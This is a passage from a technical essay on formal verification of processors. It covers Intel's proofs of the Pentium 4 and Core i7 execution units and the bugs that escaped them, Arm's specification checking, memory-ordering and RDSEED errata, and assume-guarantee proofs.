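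The Pentium division bug is a poor example of a failed proof, although one account blames a proof for it. Robert Colwell, an architect of the later Pentium Pro, wrote that engineers had shrunk the division table shortly before release, relying on a faulty proof that the change was safe, and that testers trusted the proof. *Intel's $475 million error* gives good reasons to doubt this. Colwell believed the table came from the previous processor, the 486, but the 486 used a simpler method of division that needs no table. The circuit also had eight unused rows, which engineers could easily have removed if they had been short of space.

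Intel formed a research group for formal verification in early 1995, according to O'Leary's *Chips with Confidence* (2016). In 1995 and 1996, researchers proved properties of individual blocks in the Pentium Pro's floating-point unit, which handles numbers with a fractional part. In 1997, a bug came to light in the processor's instruction for converting such numbers to integers. O'Leary's chronology doesn't show whether the bug was in a block that the researchers had examined. In 1997 and 1998, the researchers verified the complete floating-point unit against a high-level specification. O'Leary also cites a 2003 estimate that another bug like the division bug could by then have cost Intel $12 billion if it had reached shipped chips.

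### Proof as an addition to simulation on the Pentium 4

The Pentium 4, launched in November 2000, was the first Intel processor on which engineers used formal verification on a large scale while the design was still changing. They could not prove the whole design correct, as it had 42 million transistors and over a million lines of RTL, so they concentrated on the floating-point units and the instruction decoder, where earlier processors had shipped with bugs.

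Intel's engineers filed 7,855 logic bugs before tape-out. Simulation found 5,809 of them, and people reading the code found 1,554. The remaining 492 came from formal verification, equivalence checking and a few minor sources. Formal verification found over 100 of these, from more than 10,000 separate proofs.

This was a small share of the total, but Intel's engineers believed that none of their other checks before tape-out would have found about 20 of those bugs. One was in floating-point multiplication, when a program has asked for results to be rounded up. The circuit has to know whether any of the bits it drops is a one, and it records this in a "sticky bit". The sticky bit could be wrong for two inputs of the form

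*x*·2<sup>*i*+15</sup> + 2<sup>*i*</sup> and *y*·2<sup>*j*+15</sup> + 2<sup>*j*</sup>, with *i* + *j* = 54.

Their product is *xy*·2<sup>84</sup> + (*x* + *y*)·2<sup>69</sup> + 2<sup>54</sup>. Its lowest 69 bits contain a single 1, which the circuit presumably failed to detect. Random inputs meet the condition about once in 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> multiplications. Intel simulated about 2.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> clock cycles before tape-out, so even with a random multiplication in every cycle, the chance of hitting the bug would have been about one in two billion.

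Intel also studied how bugs had entered the design. These are the main causes, as shares of the bugs it analysed:

| Cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Carelessness, such as typing and copying errors | 12.7% |
| Miscommunication between people or teams | 11.4% |
| Mistakes in the plan of the processor's internal organization | 9.3% |
| Changes to logic or microcode with overlooked side effects | 9.3% |
| Special cases that the designer got wrong | 8.0% |
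| Power-saving circuits | 5.7% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 4.4% |
| Complexity of the design | 3.9% |
| Values not properly set at reset | 3.4% |
| Features defined late | 2.8% |
| Wrong checks written into the RTL | 2.8% |
| Designer misunderstood the task | 2.6% |

The table covers bugs that Intel caught, so it doesn't show which ones tend to escape. But many of these bugs began before anyone wrote faulty code. Miscommunication, planning mistakes, documentation and misunderstood tasks account for 27.7 percent. In these cases, somebody often had a wrong or incomplete idea of what the circuit should do, and the formal specification may contain the same mistake. Engineers also make mistakes when they write properties, and wrong checks account for 2.8 percent of the bugs.

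### Replacing simulation on the Core i7

For the Core 2, Intel extended its proofs from floating-point arithmetic to almost all calculations in the execution cluster. Simulation remained the main method in most other work, and Kaivola and colleagues thought that combining the two gave formal verification little chance to show its value. Thorough simulation finds most of the bugs and so gets most of the credit. The few bugs left are in such obscure parts of the design that only a very thorough and laborious proof will find them. Proving half of a block doesn't save much simulation either. Random tests aimed at foreseen scenarios also find unforeseen bugs, so engineers still have to target the proved half.

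On the Core i7, the team therefore dropped coverage-driven testing, the random simulation of listed scenarios, for the execution cluster. It still simulated the cluster for basic checks early in the project, for a moderate amount of stress testing, and as a temporary backup where proofs were late. Full-chip simulation also continued to exercise the cluster.

The cluster implements over 2,700 microinstructions, including arithmetic, address calculations and jumps. Five to eight people worked on the proofs at any one time, for a total of about twenty person-years. Kaivola and colleagues estimated that this was at the high end of the effort a simulation team would need for one cluster. Because designers kept changing the RTL, the team reran a selection of proofs every night and all of them every week.

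Much of the effort went into specifying the correct result for each microinstruction. The published manual helped with operations that programmers can see, but some microinstructions exist only inside the processor and had no precise documentation. The largest recurring difficulty was don't-cares, cases where the result is left undefined. Older software may still rely on what earlier processors did in those cases, so the engineers had to decide how far the new circuit's results could differ.

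### What the proofs covered

The central statement was that the written-back result equals the specified one whenever the constraints hold on the operation (*D*), the surrounding blocks (*D*<sub>E</sub>) and the inside of the cluster (*D*<sub>I</sub>). The team proved it separately for each operation and each port through which the processor can send that operation to the cluster.

Kaivola and Bar Kama (2022), in *Timed Causal Fanin Analysis for Symbolic Circuit Simulation*, give a small example of a proof that relies on an assumption about the rest of the processor. An adder that takes one cycle and a multiplier that takes two share an output. If a multiplication starts one cycle before an addition, both results arrive at the same time and collide. The rest of the processor has to prevent this, so the proof of the adder assumes that no multiplication started one cycle earlier. Their slides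 (2022) contrast this with the simpler assumption that no other operation is running. The simpler assumption would be wrong, because the proof would then ignore every case in which a neighbouring operation disturbs the addition.

The Core i7 team turned all the assumptions in its proofs into automatic checks and ran them during full-chip simulation. The engineers corrected many assumptions after the simulated processor did something that a proof had assumed impossible. Kaivola and colleagues found the checks extremely useful.

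The team proved the central statement by symbolic simulation, which runs the circuit on symbols instead of ones and zeros. In an eight-bit OR operation, for example, the lowest bit of the result becomes the formula *a*<sub>0</sub> ∨ *b*<sub>0</sub>, and the other seven bits follow the same pattern. One run covers all 65,536 combinations of inputs.

Signals can also have the value X, which means unknown. An AND gate outputs 0 for inputs 0 and X, because the unknown input makes no difference, but it outputs X for inputs 1 and X. Each run starts with the cluster's internal signals at X unless a condition fixes them. If the result is still correct, it is correct whatever the processor did beforehand. A run covers only the few cycles that one operation needs, but unlike a bounded proof, it need not start from the processor's starting state.

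The main limit is the size of the formulas. For multiplication they grow exponentially with the width of the inputs, so engineers divide the circuit into stages and prove each one separately. O'Leary shows how the parts fit together in a circuit that computes *AB* + *C*. The circuit first splits *B* into digits *B*<sub>n</sub>, multiplies *A* by each digit, and finally adds everything up. The proofs of the stages establish

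*B* = Σ *B*<sub>n</sub>·2<sup>*kn*</sup>, *P*<sub>n</sub> = *A*·*B*<sub>n</sub>, and *R* = Σ *P*<sub>n</sub>·2<sup>*kn*</sup> + *C*,

where *k* is the spacing of the digits in bits. Substituting the second equation into the third gives *R* = *A* Σ *B*<sub>n</sub>·2<sup>*kn*</sup> + *C*, which is *AB* + *C* by the first. A separate program, a theorem prover, checks this algebra so that no gap remains between the stages.

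The conditions in *D*<sub>I</sub> needed their own proof, because nothing guarantees that a cluster's control signals are always in the state that a calculation requires. The team derived these conditions from an inductive invariant, a statement that is true once the circuit has started up and that no permitted clock cycle can make false. For example, an invariant might include the statement "at most one of these eight selector signals is on." Such a statement may be true but impossible to prove on its own because it depends on other facts about the circuit, which the engineers then have to find and add to the invariant.

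The invariant for the Core i7 cluster grew to roughly 800 parts, mainly because of power saving. The processor stops the clock in idle sections of the circuit, and those sections keep their old values. If every clock ran all the time, a restriction on the cluster's inputs would spread through the circuit automatically. Because some clocks stop, the engineers had to show separately that many internal signals still satisfied the restriction.

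Further proofs covered bypassing, in which the cluster hands a result directly to the next operation before storing it in a register. The team also proved that stored values change only when an instruction is supposed to change them. All proofs about calculations and control were complete at tape-out, but some of the bypassing proofs and most of the stored-value proofs came later, while Intel was testing the first chips.

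### The five bugs that got past the proofs

One bug that reached silicon involved bypassing. A microinstruction produced 64-bit integer data, which the cluster passed directly to an operation that stores floating-point numbers in memory. If the data matched the floating-point representation of negative infinity, the cluster incorrectly signalled an event, which calls for special handling. The engineers had written a specification for the store, but it treated the condition for this event as a don't-care, so the proof passed despite the wrong signal.

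Another silicon escape involved the two threads, or independent programs, that each Core i7 core can run at once. The cluster keeps a bit for each thread that records whether its code runs in 64-bit mode. When updates for both threads arrived simultaneously, the cluster stored one of the values for both and lost the other. Nobody had formally verified this logic before tape-out, when the design went to the factory. The bug concerns a stored value, so the missing proof was probably one of those the team had postponed.

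In the last bug to reach silicon, the processor reported the wrong type of fault. Addresses in 64-bit mode must lie in certain valid ranges. If the processor loaded a descriptor, a table entry that describes a memory segment, across the edge of such a range, it reported a general-protection fault instead of a stack-segment fault. The execution cluster and the memory cluster exchange messages to handle such cases. The execution cluster followed the protocol for these messages correctly, but the protocol didn't produce the result that the processor's architecture requires. Proving that the cluster obeyed the protocol therefore couldn't reveal the bug.

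Full-chip testing caught the other two bugs before tape-out. In one, the processor set a flag that means "this result was rounded" for certain extremely small results that were exact. Intel had meant to change this behaviour from an earlier project, but both the RTL and the formal specification contained old material without the change, so they agreed with each other even though both were wrong.

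In the remaining bug, reading certain constants from the floating-point unit's read-only memory corrupted the result of a comparison that came next. Proofs about the control logic would have revealed the bug, but full-chip testing exposed it before the team reached those proofs.

The three specification mistakes have little in common. The engineers left the specification of the floating-point store incomplete, copied an outdated requirement for the rounding flag, and checked the segment fault against a faulty protocol. Kaivola and colleagues thought that automatically comparing the formal specifications with the reference model used in simulation would probably have revealed at least two of the mistakes.

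### How well the team's claims hold up

Kaivola and colleagues concluded that none of the missed bugs resulted from a failure in their methodology. This is right in a narrow but important sense, because the tool did not prove a false statement in any of the five cases. When a proof covered the faulty behaviour, the statement it proved was true but did not express what Intel wanted.

In a broader sense, the claim is too generous, because any method meant to replace simulation includes writing the specifications and finishing the proofs on time. Kaivola and colleagues themselves listed conditions for replacing simulation, including timely results and a close connection to the material used in simulation, and traced the five misses to failures to meet them. The method lacked the comparison that might have caught the specification mistakes, and the team was working on adding it.

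The full-chip tests also contributed to the result. They compared the design with a separate model of the whole processor, so they could expose a mistake that the cluster's RTL and specification shared. If Intel had dropped those tests too, the rounding-flag bug might well have reached silicon, because rerunning the proof would never have revealed it. The project therefore supports replacing the simulation of one cluster with formal proof, but not abandoning simulation of the whole processor.

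Kaivola and colleagues also reported that the execution cluster's three silicon escapes were the fewest of any Core i7 cluster. That is encouraging, because the cluster is large and the team had given up most of the usual testing. But they didn't publish the numbers for the other clusters, so the size of the gap is unknown. The clusters also differ in difficulty. Much of the execution cluster's work has an exact mathematical definition, whereas the memory cluster has to coordinate many events at once. On the Pentium 4, before Intel replaced simulation with proof, the memory cluster was already the largest source of hardware bugs, with about a quarter of the total. The execution team could also draw on proofs and experience from several earlier projects.

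A better comparison would be with the same cluster validated by simulation alone, but Intel had no commercial reason to do this. The team also did not publish how many bugs its proofs found, which limits any estimate of the escape rate. Elsewhere in the paper, the team more cautiously describes the quality as at least comparable to that of testing, if not superior, and the evidence better supports that claim.

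The count of three silicon escapes also comes from development. It does not directly measure errata in the Core i7 that Intel sold, and it cannot include bugs that customers discovered after 2009.

### Routine use in later processors

Intel continued to use the method. Seger (2015), in *Formal Hardware Verification*, described complete verification of more than 3,000 microinstructions in the execution cluster as routine, and as the main check on that unit before manufacture. The proofs covered control logic, power saving and test features. Kaivola and Bar Kama reported that the number of microinstructions had passed 5,000 by 2022, and that Intel had formally verified the calculations in all its Core execution engines since 2005. They said Intel made this effort because customers tend to notice errors in basic calculations and Intel usually cannot patch them.

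Intel made this verification practical by reusing earlier proofs and specifications. O'Leary reported in 2016 that many of Intel's proofs of calculations were adapted from those for the Pentium 4, and that specifications and proof scripts came to over a million lines. *Relational STE and Theorem Proving* describes a framework that engineers without special training can use to verify integer multipliers. But a reused specification can keep a requirement that the new processor was supposed to change, which is how the rounding-flag bug arose.

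The clearest recent success concerns half-precision numbers, which have only 16 bits. They are short enough that Kaivola and Bar Kama could prove even multiplication and division from input to output, without dividing the circuit into stages. They found several deep bugs within weeks. One affected an operation that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, in a mode that replaces extremely small results with zero. For one set of inputs, the exact result was

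−(1 − 2<sup>−12</sup>) × 2<sup>−14</sup>,

which is slightly closer to zero than −2<sup>−14</sup>, the limit below which the mode applies. Rounding should have moved the result to exactly −2<sup>−14</sup>, which the processor should have kept. The circuit returned zero instead. A test would need three inputs whose result falls in this tiny gap, with the special mode switched on. Kaivola and Bar Kama found the bug early enough for Intel to repair it cheaply, before the design reached silicon.

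The same engineers have used symbolic simulation to look for other kinds of flaw. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (Bar Kama and Kaivola, 2021) reports potential data leaks found in a Core design. Intel has also extended formal verification to some of its security firmware, as its paper *From Benchmarks to Proofs* describes.

Two of the difficulties from the Core i7 work appear again in these later accounts. Seger wrote that control logic was still hard to describe accurately, and that the capacity of formal tools was growing more slowly than the designs. He also drew the design process as a chain from the first ideas to the finished chip. Formal methods linked the RTL firmly to the physical layout, but he put question marks at the earlier steps, where people turn an architecture into a detailed plan and the plan into RTL. The segment-fault bug came from these earlier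 steps.

None of these later publications gives a list of missed bugs like the one for the Core i7. They show that Intel continued to find the method worthwhile and that it caught bugs that tests would probably have missed. They don't show whether fewer bugs in the execution cluster now escape detection.

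## Wrong specifications and properties nobody wrote

A proof can succeed on a faulty circuit even if the tool works correctly, the assumptions hold and the engineers have finished every proof they planned. This can happen in three ways. A divider, which is a circuit that divides one whole number by another, can illustrate them.

Formal verification can miss a bug when the specification is wrong. Suppose the manual says that the divider rounds towards zero, so that −7 divided by 2 gives −3. The designer and the verification engineer both misread this as rounding down, so the circuit and the formal specification both give −4. The proof succeeds because the circuit matches the specification, but programs get the wrong answer.

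The second is a harmful don't-care. The manual leaves the result of dividing by zero undefined, so the engineer lets the circuit return anything in that case. The circuit returns whatever its result register last held, which may be another program's data.

The third is a missing property. The engineer's properties cover only the quotient, not how long the division takes. The divider always returns the right quotient but finishes sooner when the quotient is small, so a program that measures the delay can learn something about numbers it isn't allowed to see.

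The circuit satisfies every written property in all three cases. Two of Intel's misses on the Core i7 are examples, since the outdated rounding flag was a wrong specification and the floating-point store was a harmful don't-care.

### What Arm found in its own specification

Verification engineers take much of their formal specification from the architecture manual, which can also be wrong. *Trustworthy Specifications of ARM v8-A and v8-M System Level Architecture* (Reid, 2016) describes a five-year project at Arm to turn its manuals into a specification that a computer can execute. The v8-A architecture is for phones and other devices that run full operating systems, and v8-M is for microcontrollers. Together, their manuals had over 6,000 pages, with over 50,000 lines of pseudocode, an informal programming notation that defines what each instruction does.

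The first clean-up changed about 12 percent of the lines. Reid considered these low-grade errors, which caused problems for software tools but would have misled few human readers.

The team found a more serious problem when it ran Arm's conformance tests on the specification. These include over 11,000 test programs for the 64-bit architecture alone. One test failed because the manual's English text and its pseudocode disagreed. The test had originally followed the pseudocode, while Arm's reference simulator followed the English. Somebody had noticed the conflict and changed the test to match the simulator, so three of the four sources agreed. The architects then said that the pseudocode was right, and Arm corrected the text, the test and the simulator.

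An executable specification describes what a processor does, but it is a poor guide to what the processor must never do. A presentation by Arm (2017) gives the example of a company that has audited every access to its privileged registers, and then adds a new instruction without the necessary privilege check. The existing tests still pass because none of them use the new instruction. A processor proved to follow this specification exactly would still let ordinary programs access a privileged register.

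To find such mistakes, Reid (2017), in *Who guards the guards?*, wrote a second set of rules about v8-M as a whole, taking many of them from the English text. One rule concerns lockup, a state in which the processor stops executing because it has met a fault that it cannot report. The manual lists four ways out of lockup, and Reid's version reads

Fell(LockedUp) ⇒ Called(TakeColdReset) ∨ Called(TakeReset) ∨ Rose(Halted) ∨ Called(ExceptionEntry).

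"Fell" means a condition was true before a step and false after it, and "Rose" means the opposite. "Called" means the specification ran a particular function during the step. An automatic solver then searches for any step that breaks the rule.

In *Defining interfaces between hardware and software* (2019), Reid describes trying the method on a bug that the architects had already found. When an exception interrupts a program, the processor should record in one bit of a register which of its two stacks the program was using. The architects told Reid that this bit was sometimes wrong, but not why. He wrote a rule that the bit must match the stack selected before the exception. The solver found a case in which the processor failed to save the program's state, could not escalate the fault and went into lockup. The architects confirmed that this was a possible symptom of their bug, and the rule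 held after their proposed correction.

The method found twelve bugs, including two security bugs, in a specification that Arm had already tested heavily. None had affected a processor, which Reid attributed to Arm's tests and to the overlap between the specification's English text and its formal part. Engineers who relied on the formal part alone would therefore have had less protection.

The English text contained mistakes too. One sentence about lockup had been true of the previous architecture, but nobody had updated it. Where the English was ambiguous, Reid often formalized several readings, checked which of them the specification satisfied, and asked the architects whether they had intended that reading. He had to ask, because otherwise he would have fitted the second set of rules to the first and repeated its mistakes.

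The proofs themselves remained incomplete. Reid (2017), in *Formal validation of the Arm v8-M specification*, reported these results for 38 invariants, which must hold after every step, and 23 other properties:

| Result | Without security extension | With security extension |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants proved | 36 | 33 |
| Other properties proved | 21 | 19 |
| Properties that failed | 1 | 2 |
| Proofs that ran out of time | 3 | 7 |

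Each proof assumes that all the invariants held before the step, so one false invariant could invalidate the proofs of the others. Reid therefore used the method to find bugs and did not claim that it guaranteed the specification was correct.

### Choosing where anything is allowed

Engineers have good reasons to use don't-cares. If the manual leaves a result undefined, requiring a particular value would make the proof fail on correct designs and might force designers to add useless logic. Inside the chip, a block often outputs meaningless data during cycles when its "valid" signal is off. The engineer exempts those cycles because the next block should ignore the data.

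Such an exemption is safe only if nobody uses the value. Engineers can test this by feeding X, which represents an unknown value, into the receiving block in the exempted cases. If X reaches a result that matters, the exemption was a mistake. This test covers only receivers inside the model, so it can't show whether customers' programs will use the value.

Vendors also usually limit what a processor may do in cases the specification leaves undefined. Arm labels many of these cases UNPREDICTABLE, but still forbids the processor to hang or to do anything the program couldn't have done with ordinary instructions at its current or a lower privilege level. An engineer who skips all UNPREDICTABLE cases leaves these limits unchecked. Reid's rules for v8-M had this gap because his tool covered only steps with no UNPREDICTABLE behavior.

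Even where the exemption begins can be unclear. Some Arm instructions take effect only if a condition holds. On v8-M, an UNDEFINED instruction does nothing when its condition is false, but an UNPREDICTABLE one is UNPREDICTABLE whether or not its condition holds. The architects had recently clarified this, but Reid's team had assumed that both kinds do nothing when the condition is false. When they compared a processor with the specification, the tool therefore reported an apparent bug in the processor, which was in fact correct. Testing had not revealed the misunderstanding because it is very hard to write a useful test for an instruction that may do almost anything.

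Backward compatibility is a stricter requirement than matching the manual, because older software may depend on undefined results. Intel's engineers had to consider this on the Core i7. Even Arm's test writers relied on behaviour that Arm had never promised. A test might check that a reserved register field was zero, as it had been in every processor tested so far, and many of the microcontroller tests depended on UNPREDICTABLE behaviour without anyone noticing. If a vendor changes an undefined result, its new processor may break customers' software while still matching the manual. This would not be an erratum by the vendors' definitions, but customers would still experience it as a bug.

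Intel and AMD specified SYSRET, an instruction that returns from the operating system to a program, in slightly different ways. Reid notes that this inconsistency led to a bug in the Xen hypervisor that let attackers gain privileges on Intel processors. Proving that each processor obeyed its own vendor's specification could not have revealed the mismatch.

### Loads in the wrong order on the Cortex-A9

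Memory-ordering rules determine which values a processor may read while another is writing to the same memory. For a long time, it was unclear what the right specification of these rules was. ARM's *Cortex-A9 MPCore Programmer Advice Notice Read-after-Read Hazards* (2011) describes an erratum in all revisions of the Cortex-A9, a core used in phones and tablets at the time. If one processor writes A and then B to the same location while another reads that location twice, the second processor may read B first and then A, the older value.

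The erratum affects only programs that share data between processors without locks. Placing a barrier, an instruction that enforces order, between the two reads prevents the error. ARM asked compiler developers to add a barrier after every read of a variable marked as volatile, and programmers to recompile the affected code. It recommended making these barriers optional because they could slow down device drivers.

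In *Herding cats* (2013), Alglave, Maranget and Tautschnig found the same bug by running litmus tests, tiny programs that provoke one particular ordering of reads and writes. They ran 9,761 generated tests for Arm processors on chips from Nvidia, Qualcomm, Apple and Samsung. All the machines showed the bug, although it was much less frequent on designs newer than the Cortex-A9. The simplest test gave the wrong order in about 10 million of 95 billion runs, or one in 9,500.

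That is frequent for a fault that ARM said occurs "in very rare circumstances", but ordinary programs seldom read the same shared location twice in quick succession. When the fault does make a program fail, the cause is hard to find. Whitchurch (2019), in *buffer*, reported that reading files in a loop on a dual-core Cortex-A9 always failed eventually, after hundreds of hours, although the storage hardware returned no error. Whitchurch traced the failure to the erratum eight years after ARM's notice. Intel also lists the erratum for its Arria 10 SX, a programmable chip that contains Cortex-A9 cores.

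Arm's manual then described memory ordering only in prose, so researchers who wanted a formal model had to work it out from the text, conversations with designers and tests on real chips. If a chip does something the model forbids, either may be wrong, and more testing cannot settle which. The first model Alglave and colleagues tried on Arm chips forbade behaviour that they observed in 1,500 tests. One forbidden behaviour, the reversed reads, was a bug that Arm had acknowledged. But designers described another, which appeared on a Qualcomm chip, as desirable, so the researchers changed their model to permit it. After allowing for both, they found that 31 tests still disagreed with the model, and they attributed these to further bugs.

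The rule that two reads of the same location must stay in order is not obvious. One version of the Sparc architecture officially allowed them to swap, as did IBM's machines before the Power4. A verification engineer who followed either example could have proved the Cortex-A9 correct despite its erratum, which lets such reads swap.

Like most errata, ARM's notice doesn't explain how the bug escaped detection. A wrong or missing property is more likely when rules are written only in prose, but that doesn't show that either was the reason the bug was missed. Reid's executable specification would not have settled the question, because in 2016 it still didn't cover memory ordering.

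### Leaks in a unit that Intel had long verified

In January 2018, researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secrets from processors that compute correct results. Security then became a larger part of validation at Intel. The company had already been proving the execution cluster's calculations correct for many years. Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021) checked the cluster for a new kind of fault, microinstructions whose output could contain data unrelated to their inputs.

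They concentrated on microinstructions without a fully defined result, such as a division by zero or an operation that only sets flags. The functional proofs left some or all of the output unchecked in these cases. Old data in circuits whose clocks have stopped may then reach the output.

Symbolic simulation made the leak check fairly simple because it already produces a formula for each output bit. The check only lists the symbols in that formula. If the formula for dividing *a* by *b* contains a bit of *c*, an operand of an earlier operation, then some of *c* can reach the output. The engineers can see this without deciding what the correct output is. A program filtered out the expected symbols, and the engineers traced the rest to their source.

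The check covered about 2,000 microinstructions. Of these, 89.4 percent had a completely specified result, and another 8.4 percent had undefined output that contained only expected data. The remaining 2.2 percent, or about 44 microinstructions, failed. Bar Kama and Kaivola traced them to several potential leakage mechanisms, none of which Intel had known about. The work took six to eight weeks.

The published results don't show that an attacker could exploit these potential leaks or that any processor on sale had them, so the leaks don't count as errata. They are still good evidence about don't-cares, because about a fifth of the microinstructions with an undefined result failed the check. They also show that a harmful don't-care and a missing property can be the same gap. The specification allowed any value, including other programs' data, and nobody had written a property about where the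 value came from.

### Why speculative-execution leaks break no functional property

A functional property specifies what the result must be. *Specifications* (Reid, 2018) gives the example that after an addition instruction finishes, the destination register must contain the sum of the two inputs. This property doesn't cover how long the addition takes or what it leaves in the cache.

Speculative-execution attacks exploit these omissions. When a processor reaches a branch whose outcome it has not yet computed, it predicts the outcome and continues executing. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results. Suppose a program checks that an index *i* lies inside an array, then reads a byte *k* from position *i* and reads position 64*k* in a table. The attacker first supplies valid indexes, which train the processor to predict that the check will succeed, and then supplies an index that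 points to a secret outside the array. The processor wrongly predicts success, reads the secret byte and fetches the matching part of the table into its cache. It then detects the misprediction and restores its registers.

Every register and memory location now has the value that the manual requires, so the processor has violated no functional property. But part of the table is still in the cache. The attacker times a read from each part and learns *k* from which read is fast.

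A property that forbids this has to compare two runs. Let *s* and *s*′ be two starting states that differ only in the secret, and let *Obs* be everything the attacker can measure, including time. The requirement is

*Obs*(*s*) = *Obs*(*s*′).

No single run can violate this property, because a fast read from one part of the table is legal by itself. Engineers can check the property by placing two copies of the design side by side in one model, which makes the proof much larger. They also have to decide what to include in *Obs*. If they leave out cache timing, the proof may succeed despite the leak. Requiring equality for every program would be too strict, since many programs reveal something through their timing even without speculation. The property therefore needs to exclude anything a program would reveal without speculation.

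Arm used a related check while it was designing the security extensions of v8-M, which separate secure from non-secure software. To respond quickly to interrupts, the processor postpones saving its floating-point registers until the interrupt handler uses them. Reid's team wanted to know whether a non-secure handler could see secure data in the meantime, so they followed the data through the executable specification for every combination of modes. This kind of analysis found mistakes in how Arm had written the specification and possible attacks that the architects had not considered. Comparing the specification with the architects' intentions would have missed those attacks, because the intentions were incomplete.

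### Random numbers that are legal one at a time

The RDSEED instruction on AMD's Zen 5 processors returned zero too often. This fault involves another requirement that functional properties don't express. RDSEED sets a flag, CF, to 1 when it succeeds. If no random number is available, CF should be 0 and the program should try again.

Each zero marked as successful is legal by itself, and so are a thousand of them in a row. A correct 16-bit generator would produce such a row with probability 2<sup>−16,000</sup>, which is absurdly small but not zero. No property of a single run can therefore rule out a sequence of returned values. The requirement concerns a probability,

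P(*value* = 0 | *CF* = 1) = 2<sup>−16</sup>,

and an ordinary proof about RTL doesn't deal with probabilities. It typically treats the random source as an input that may take any value at any time.

A statistical test would have taken little effort. A correct 16-bit generator returns three or more zeros in only about one of every 1.7 million runs of 1,000 successful calls, so three zeros in one run would have been strong evidence of a fault.

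AMD's bulletin points to a possible cause, a "misclassification of failure as success". AMD's *CVE-2025-62626* (2025), the public vulnerability record, classifies the fault as improper handling of insufficient entropy (too little randomness). If this is right, engineers could have written an ordinary property of the circuit's internals: CF may be 1 only if the generator has delivered a new number. A proof tool could check this property on single runs, even though nobody could state the fault in terms of the returned values alone. AMD hasn't published whether it had such a property or had formally verified this circuit. The property would not be enough by itself, because a generator that delivers new but biased numbers satisfies it.

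One of AMD's temporary workarounds was for software to treat every zero as a failure and try again. This also rejects legitimate zeros, leaving 65,535 possible values. It loses about 0.00002 bits of randomness out of 16, which is negligible for most purposes.

### Remedies and their limits

A second description of the same behaviour can expose a wrong specification, unless both contain the same mistake. Reid calls a shared mistake a common-mode failure, and a later presentation by Arm (2018) lists redundancy as essential for detecting errors. But each additional description can become outdated or develop its own mistakes, as Arm's English text, tests and simulator did.

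Machine-readable instruction set specifications reduce the need for manual copies. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) verified a small open-source Microsoft processor that restricts which memory each pointer can access. Its official specification is written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. They wrote a program to translate Sail into a reference model for a commercial proof tool, which avoided the slow manual translation that had delayed earlier work. They found around 30 bugs in the design, four of which broke the processor's central security rule that software can never widen the access rights of a pointer it has received.

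This is strong evidence that the approach finds hardware bugs. The approach offers less protection against mistakes in the Sail text, since Ploix and colleagues establish only that the hardware matches that text. If a vendor generates the manual, the simulator and the reference model from one source, a mistake in the source will appear in all three, so comparing them won't reveal it. The source therefore still needs to be checked against a second description of a different kind. Reid's rules and the rule about access rights are good candidates because they are short enough for an architect to judge without reading thousands of lines of code.

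In mutation testing, engineers look for missing properties by deliberately inserting faults into the RTL and rerunning the proofs. If they tie both grant outputs of an arbiter to zero and the proof of "never two grants" still succeeds, they need another property. Proofs also still succeed when the fault is inside a don't-care, which gives engineers a list of exemptions to review. But the method treats the existing RTL as correct. If the RTL and the specification contain the same wrong rounding flag, changing the flag in the RTL makes the proof fail, so the wrong property looks strong. Engineers also can't insert faults into a feature that the designers forgot to build.

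A completeness check asks whether the properties leave only one possible behaviour. Let *P*(*i*, *o*) mean that outputs *o* satisfy all the properties for inputs *i*, where both may be sequences over many clock cycles. The properties are complete if

*P*(*i*, *o*) ∧ *P*(*i*, *o*′) ⇒ *o* = *o*′.

The arbiter fails this check if its only property is "never two grants", because when both users request the port, that property allows a grant to the first, to the second or to neither. The engineer can add a rule, or declare a don't-care if the choice doesn't matter. However, a complete set of properties can still be wrong. A specification that a divider always rounds down is complete even if the divider should round differently. The check also covers only the outputs that the engineer has listed, so properties that are complete for register values may permit any timing.

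Machine-readable specifications also have gaps in scope. RISC-V International, which maintains the open RISC-V instruction set, chose a Sail model as its official reference in 2020. Groups that propose extensions are supposed to extend the model too, but some have received waivers. Arm's executable specification of 2016 excluded debugging, performance monitoring and memory ordering. A specification with the same scope would not have covered 25 of the 74 errata on the Intel and AMD lists examined earlier, because they concern performance counters, tracing or debugging.

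## Assumptions and interactions between separately checked parts

A processor can fail even if every block satisfies its own formal specification. Engineers usually verify blocks separately because formal tools cannot handle a complete chip. *HardFails* (Dessouky, Gens and colleagues, 2019) reports that JasperGold, a widely used commercial tool, ran out of memory and crashed while loading an entire open-source chip design. The 91 modules relevant to one of the paper's bugs had fewer than 7,000 lines of code but about 1.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> possible states. Verifying a block separately requires assumptions about its neighbours. A bug can escape if an assumption is false or if the rules by which the blocks cooperate are wrong.

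### How two proofs support each other

In an assume-guarantee proof, engineers prove each of two blocks correct under assumptions about the other. They then have to show that each block does what the other's proof assumed.

Suppose a sender passes numbers to a receiver. The sender switches on a request signal *r* and puts the number on the data wires *d*. The receiver takes the number in any cycle in which it switches on an acknowledgement signal *k*. Every number must arrive exactly once. The complete argument has four steps:

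1. The sender's engineer assumes *P*: in the first cycle of a request, *k* is off. Under this assumption she proves *Q*: *r* and *d* stay unchanged until *k* comes on, and *r* is off in the cycle after that.
2. The receiver's engineer assumes *Q* and proves *R*: every request gets exactly one acknowledgement, no later than its fourth cycle.
3. One of them proves that the receiver satisfies *P* as long as the sender satisfies *Q*.
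4. Together, *P*, *Q* and *R* imply that every number arrives exactly once.

This looks circular, because the proof of *Q* relies on *P* and the proof of *P* relies on *Q*. It is valid if one of the two blocks reacts with a delay. Here the sender's output in cycle *t* depends only on the acknowledgements of earlier cycles, so the two proofs establish

*P* holds up to cycle *t* − 1 ⇒ *Q* holds up to cycle *t*,

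*Q* holds up to cycle *t* ⇒ *P* holds up to cycle *t*.

From the first cycle onwards, each statement justifies the assumption used to prove the other in the next cycle. Without this delay, the argument can fail. Suppose one block copies signal *x* to *y* and the other copies *y* to *x* in the same cycle. Then *y* is 0 whenever *x* is 0, and *x* is 0 whenever *y* is 0, but this doesn't prove that either signal is 0, because both can stay at 1 forever.

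Now suppose the engineers skip step 3. The sender's designer relied on *P*, so the sender ignores *k* in the first cycle of a request. The receiver, however, acknowledges at once whenever it is idle. When the sender transmits the number 7, this happens:

| Cycle | *r* | *d* | *k* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 | The receiver takes 7, but the sender ignores the acknowledgement |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | The receiver takes 7 again, and the sender ends its request |
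| 3 | 0 | – | 0 | The receiver has taken two numbers instead of one |

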